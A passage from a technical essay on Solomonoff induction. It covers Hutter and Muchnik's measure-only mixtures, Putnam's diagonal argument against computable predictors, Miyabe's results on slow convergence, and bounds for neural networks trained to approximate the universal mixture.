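D mixes only measures, like Solomonoff's first mixture of 1964. It draws them from a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and gives the k-th entry, if it is a measure, the weight k⁻⁶ · 2⁻ᵏ. If we stop after the first k entries, the mixture is computable, although nobody may know which program computes it. That program needs a k-bit table recording which of those entries are measures. If the source is one of these measures, the proof for computable predictors applies, so the finite mixture converges to the source on every sequence that is random with respect to the source.

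Hutter and Muchnik still have to show that the later entries do little harm. Adding the k-th entry changes the predictions by an expected total distance proportional to its weight. To turn this expectation into a bound for a single random sequence, they must multiply it by about k² · 2ᵏ, because the program contains the k-bit table. The factor 2ᵏ cancels the 2⁻ᵏ in the weight, leaving a bound of about k⁻⁴, which has a finite sum over k. The proof therefore relies on weights that shrink much faster than those of M.

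A serious drawback of D is that nobody can list the genuine measures. Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that no program can approximate D, even with estimates that may rise and fall. They therefore built W, which a program can approximate from below. W includes every semimeasure on the list, but cuts off those that lose probability. It uses a semimeasure's values on strings of n bits only if, for some m ≥ n, the semimeasure's values on all strings of m bits sum to more than 1 − 1/m.

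The earlier program that simulates the 0.7 coin, with a 0.1 chance of stopping before each toss, shows how this works:

| Length n | Probability of printing at least n bits | Required: more than 1 − 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.800 |

The program meets the requirement only up to length 3, so W gives it the value 0 on all longer strings. A measure always has a total of 1, so it stays in the mixture. Any other semimeasure drops out at some length, because its total stays below 1 by a fixed amount while the requirement approaches 1. On a random sequence, the ratio of W to D therefore goes to 1, and W's predictions converge to D's.

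This also removes the semimeasure ν that made M's predictions fail. The values of ν over all strings of a given length sum to the number whose binary digits are the bits of α. That number is below 1, so ν drops out of W after finitely many steps. Rescaling ν would turn it into a measure, but no program could then approximate it from below.

W still dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem holds for it, as does the log-loss guarantee against every computable predictor. But W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the guarantee for programs that may stop, restricted to the runs that never do, no longer follows. The bound on the expected total Hellinger distance is also much larger. For the k-th entry on the list, it is about k · ln 2 for D and W, but grows only like ln k for M. A source with a 100-bit program can come around position 2¹⁰⁰, which makes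 the bound almost 10³⁰ for W, compared with about 69 for M.

On single random sequences, the bound for D is even worse, growing like 2ᵏ, or doubly exponentially in the length of the source's program. Hutter and Muchnik found no rate for the convergence of W to D.

In 2020 Alexey Milovanov proposed predicting the next bit with the single distribution that best explains the data so far, instead of averaging over hypotheses. He proved a counterpart of Solomonoff's theorem for this rule and showed that it avoids the failure on Martin-Löf random sequences.

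### How much does the failure matter?

Saarinen calls his results an "additional blow" to the view that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. He grants that α looks as if an adversary who knows M chose it. But α is also Martin-Löf random, so he argues that it counts as typical of the source and that sequences like it could occur in real data.

This argument relies too heavily on calling α "typical". The Martin-Löf random sequences have probability 1, but so do the 2-random ones, and M converges on all of those. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence on which M fails is therefore 0. α is typical only in the sense that it passes every randomness test that ordinary programs can carry out.

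A computable adversary couldn't exploit the failure either. To print α, the adversary would have to decide whether M(x0) exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, which no program can do at every step. If the adversary used current estimates of M instead, the resulting sequence would be computable, and M converges on every computable sequence. An adversary who follows a program that also flips coins, and who never stops printing, is a computable source, so M almost surely converges to the adversary's probabilities.

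Saarinen also thinks that the failures make M less likely to be optimal in Sterkenburg's sense, which requires a method to predict at least as successfully as any other on any data. The failures don't have this effect if we measure success by log loss, as Sterkenburg does in his optimality theorem. On the first n bits of α, the fair coin has a log loss of n bits. M's loss is at least n, because M assigns those bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and it exceeds n by at most the length of the coin's program. M can be wrong about a fixed fraction of the bits forever and still lose at most a constant more than the coin, because its gains and losses relative to the coin cancel.

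The failure refutes the claim that M finds the true probabilities on every random sequence. It also weakens the case for M as the one natural predictor. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors of this type, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. D and W arguably agree better with the theory of randomness than M does, and D supports Sterkenburg's view that a mixture of genuine measures is enough.

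For someone who only wants to predict, however, replacing M with W would be a poor choice. It would guarantee convergence on a set of sequences that has probability 0 under the true source, but it would make the bound on the expected error far weaker for all but the first few sources on the list.

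## Does a computable approximation keep the guarantee?

No program can compute the predictions of M, D or W, so anyone who has to predict must use something else. Solomonoff's proof requires only dominance, so a computable predictor still has a finite expected total error on every source it dominates. But no computable predictor dominates every computable source. For any computable predictor, a simple procedure produces a computable sequence on which that predictor fails.

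### Putnam's procedure

Putnam published the argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be designing a universal learning machine. Such a machine should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but Putnam showed that no machine can meet both requirements.

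Take any computable predictor. At each step, compute the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 after the bits so far, choose a bit that it rates at 0.5 or less, and add that bit to the sequence. A program can print the whole sequence, because it only has to run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 0.5, so it never converges, and its log loss on the first n bits is at least n bits. (A program that computes probabilities to finite precision can't always tell whether a value is exactly 0.5. It can choose a bit rated at 0.6 or less instead, and the predictor still fails to converge.)

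For example, Laplace's rule starts by giving 0 and 1 probability ½ each, and we choose 0 whenever there is a tie. The rule then gives 1 a probability of ⅓, so we choose 1, which produces another tie. The sequence is 010101…, and the rule gives its bits the probabilities ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on. It misses the obvious pattern because it only counts zeros and ones.

We could repair the rule by mixing it with a predictor that is certain of 010101…. The mixture is computable and converges on that sequence, but applying the procedure to the mixture produces a new sequence on which it fails. The new sequence doesn't have to be complicated, because its program consists of the predictor's program and a fixed number of extra bits. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program therefore fails on a sequence whose complexity is at most slightly above 1,000 bits.

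Carnap replied that he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example of an excluded law was that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. His restriction avoids the problem but gives up the aim of detecting every computable pattern.

Putnam believed scientists escape the argument because they work with theories. They can adopt the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and will eventually settle on the true one if anybody proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that a Bayesian mixture does equally well, since it converges on the true hypothesis if the mixture includes it. No program can list all the computable hypotheses for either method, so Putnam's argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

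### Predictions that are computable only in the limit

M detects every computable pattern, so it can't be computable. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can do the same for the prediction M(1|x). The proof uses the sequence of repeated bits on which M's values for the even bits don't converge to 1. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that adapts Putnam's procedure.

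No program can approximate M's predictions from below. Suppose one could. A second program could then use its estimates to search for a number of ones after which the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds 0.5. The search succeeds because M converges on 111…. The second program prints that many ones and then a 0, to which M gives a probability below 0.5. It then searches for a number of further ones after which the estimate again exceeds 0.5, and succeeds because M also converges on the sequence that continues with ones forever. It prints those ones and another 0, and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives a probability below 0.5 to infinitely many of its bits, which contradicts M's convergence on every computable sequence.

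The proof relies on an estimate from below never falling back under 0.5 after passing it, but estimates of M(1|x) can both rise and fall. M's predictions are therefore only limit computable. This means that a program's estimates converge to the right value, but no program can determine in general when they are close. The normalised predictor's values are limit computable too. Leike and Hutter also considered removing from M the programs that stop printing, but for some reference machines the result is not even limit computable.

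Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal predictor must be at least limit computable, or it would be useless in practice. They compare limit computation to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer. Sterkenburg points out that someone who has to predict now must decide when to stop. A computable stopping rule, such as "run the approximation for 2ⁿ steps before predicting bit n", turns the method into a computable predictor, which Putnam's procedure defeats. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it by running a program.

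The philosopher Sven Neth concludes, as Sterkenburg reports, that two computable approximations of M may never agree, even on data from a computable source. Defenders of M therefore can't both answer the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations and answer the objection about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence. Neth is right about approximations in general, but if two approximations both dominate the source, their predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities and hence to each other.

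### Comparing computable predictors

Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to approximate M has little content, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some reference machine and some limits on computation. Miyabe (2025), in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions*, compares predictors in a way that doesn't depend on the machine. He calls a predictor ξ more general than ν if ξ dominates ν. He proves that this holds exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every source, ξ's expected total divergence is at most ν's plus c.

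One half of the proof repeats a step from Solomonoff's. If ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for every string x, then ξ's total divergence exceeds ν's by at most ln(1/w). For the other half, take any string x to which ν gives a positive probability, and consider a source that prints x with certainty and then follows ν's predictions. On this source, ν's total divergence is exactly ln(1/ν(x)), because ν's predictions match the source after x. The total for ξ is at least ln(1/ξ(x)). So if ξ's total never exceeds ν's by more than c, then ξ(x) ≥ e^(−c)·ν(x) for every x.

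Mixing two predictors in equal parts gives one that is more general than either and adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total log loss of either on any source. The repair of Laplace's rule used such a mixture. Since a predictor can always be made more general this way, no computable predictor is the most general. Miyabe therefore studies what happens once a predictor is general enough. A property holds for all sufficiently general predictors if, for some computable predictor ν, every computable predictor that dominates ν has the property.

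This partly answers Sterkenburg, because it gives a clear sense in which one computable predictor can be better than another, although many pairs are not comparable. But c can be large, so a more general predictor may do worse for a long time. Sterkenburg's complaint that the theory doesn't identify which approximations are better in the short term is still unanswered.

### How slowly the errors vanish

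Miyabe proves that, for every computable source, the expected total divergence of any sufficiently general computable predictor is a finite number whose binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence. A program can approximate this number from below by adding up the expected divergences step by step, but no computable function g(n) that falls to 0 can bound the divergence expected after step n. If one did, a program could compute the total to any precision by adding terms until g(n) was small enough, and a computable number is never Martin-Löf random.

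A theorem by George Barmpalias and Andrew Lewis-Pye, which Miyabe uses, gives a stronger result. The remaining divergence eventually exceeds every computable function that steadily decreases to 0. For any two sufficiently general predictors, the ratio of their remaining divergences approaches a positive constant, so switching from one to the other can reduce the remaining divergence only by a constant factor in the long run.

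The slowness comes from assigning probability to sources that change late. Miyabe's proof mixes the true source μ with hypotheses that, for each n, agree with μ for n steps and then print one fixed continuation. The weights of these hypotheses add up to a random number s below 1. Data from μ almost surely rule out all of them eventually, and the mixture's total divergence is ln(1/(1−s)), which is random because s is. The mixture is still computable, because at any step all the hypotheses that have not yet departed from μ make the same prediction. Any predictor that dominates this mixture must also reserve some probability for late departures.

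If the source is a single computable sequence, Miyabe can describe the individual errors. Let K^h(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints n within a time limit h, where h is a computable function of the length of n in binary. The error at step n is then about 2^(−K^h(n)), in the following sense:

- For every computable predictor that dominates the sequence's source, there is a time limit h such that the error is at most a constant times 2^(−K^h(n)).
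- For every time limit h, all sufficiently general computable predictors have an error of at least a constant times 2^(−K^h(n)).

M's own errors behave roughly like 2^(−K(n)), so the computable predictor differs from M in leaving out slow programs. Suppose the earlier source prints m ones and then zeros forever, where m has 1,000 binary digits and a 50-bit program. M loses about 50 bits at the switch. The computable predictor loses about 1,000 bits if the 50-bit program exceeds its time limit and no program within the limit is much shorter than m itself.

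Miyabe summarises his results by saying that the errors converge to zero more slowly than any computable function. For single errors, this holds only in the sense that no computable bound on them steadily decreases to 0. The error at every step is itself computable if the predictor and the sequence are. Let T(k) be the longest time that any program of at most k bits runs before halting. A program can find T(k) by running that slowest program and counting the steps, which takes little more than T(k) steps. With a generous enough time limit, K^h(T(k)) is therefore at most k plus a constant, and the error at step T(k) is at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. Since T grows faster than any computable function, the errors at these steps eventually exceed any such bound.

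Miyabe also considers sources whose next-bit probabilities all stay at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, such as the 0.7 coin. For these sources, the expected total of the squared differences is finite and random for all sufficiently general predictors. The differences are squared because the divergence at each step is proportional to the squared difference, up to constant factors. A divergence of 0.0001 corresponds to an error of about 0.0001 on a deterministic sequence, but about 0.0065 for the 0.7 coin. Miyabe therefore describes convergence as much slower for these sources.

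### Networks trained to imitate M

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) approximates M by training neural networks on the output of a universal machine. The machine runs random programs, and the networks are trained to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it, minimising log loss. If the machine ran without limits, its outputs would be samples from M, and the predictor with the lowest expected log loss would be M. Because programs can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print without end, the researchers limit the program length, the number of steps and the output length. As these limits grow, the distribution of the outputs approaches M. The main target is the normalised predictor, because a network's probabilities sum to 1.

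The trained network converges to this target only if it can represent the target and training finds that representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. In their experiments, larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on data from universal machines also did well on other tasks. On data from Markov sources with a variable memory length, the largest networks matched the optimal Bayesian predictor. This is good evidence that networks can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture. However, the optimal predictor for those sources is computable, so the test doesn't show how close a network can come to M.

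Putnam's procedure also works on a trained network. If the network takes only the last k bits as input, the procedure's next bit depends only on those k bits, so the sequence eventually repeats with a period of at most 2ᵏ, yet the network never learns it.

### Close on average, far off on one source

A review by some of the same researchers, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, left open what happens when training is imperfect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* takes up this question. It uses a universal mixture ξ of proper computable measures, with weights w proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), and calls a predictor ρ close to ξ if the divergence

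E log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x))

is at most η bits for strings x of every length. The expectation here is over data drawn from the mixture, not from the true source. The divergence is therefore the extra log loss that ρ has on the training distribution, which is what training tries to reduce.

For a source with weight w, the paper proves that ρ's expected total squared error is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

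This total counts the squared differences for both possible values of the next bit. The term η/w appears because the source may supply only a share w of the training data. If ρ does worse than the mixture by η/w bits on that share, its average loss rises by only η.

The lower bound shows that this can happen. Take a source that prints one fixed sequence, and let q be the probability the mixture gives to some initial segment of it. Let ρ agree with the mixture everywhere, except that after this segment it gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each for the next N steps along the sequence. Data from the mixture reach each of these steps with probability at most q, and changing the prediction there adds at most one bit to the divergence, so the total divergence is at most qN. We can therefore choose N to be η/q, rounded down. The source always reaches these steps, and each adds ½ to the total squared error.

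For infinitely many sources, some initial segment contains nearly all the information in the source's program, so q is at most a constant times 2^(−K(μ)). The paper uses hard-to-compress strings followed by endless zeros. The total error can then be of order η·2^(K(μ)). The table shows the results for η = 0.01 bits, assuming w and q both equal 2^(−K(μ)).

| Length of the source's program | Bound for the exact mixture | Error that a close predictor can have | Upper bound for any close predictor |
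|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 5 | 22 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | 5,242 | 11,520 |
| 30 bits | 20.8 | 5.4 million | 11.8 million |

For the 20-bit source, ρ predicts ½ for 10,485 steps in a row on a sequence that the exact mixture would soon predict almost perfectly. Averaged over the training data, ρ's log loss is at most 0.01 bits higher than the mixture's.

By the upper bound, a predictor with finite divergence from the mixture has finite expected total error on every computable source. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor achieves this, so every computable predictor's divergence from the mixture is infinite over an unlimited number of steps. A direct calculation also shows this. The mixture gives every initial segment of Putnam's sequence a probability of at least w, the sequence's weight in the mixture, while the predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most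 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence over n steps is therefore at least wn − 1. This means the paper's bounds can apply to a trained network only up to a fixed number of steps. The restriction is mild if the sequence has a 1,000-bit program, because w is then around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and wn − 1 stays negative for any realistic n.

ρ can make large errors on a few sources and still predict well on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that, averaged over sources by their weights in the mixture, ρ's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most η · ln 2, or about 0.007 in the example. The extra error of 5,242 on the 20-bit source adds only 0.005 to this average because the source's weight is about one in a million.

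The average is reassuring only if the sources we meet have roughly the same distribution as those in training. If we average using another reference machine's weights, and program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the bound on the extra error contains a term of order 4ᶜ·η. For c = 10 and η = 0.01, this term is already about 10,000.

One remedy is to change the training data. If a share λ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of sources, the bound on the extra error for that family is of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however small the family's original weight was. With λ = 1% and η = 0.01, the two terms are 6.6 and 1. But choosing the family before training is itself an inductive assumption. Sterkenburg argues that every computable method needs such assumptions, and that examining them is more useful than trying to approximate a universal predictor.
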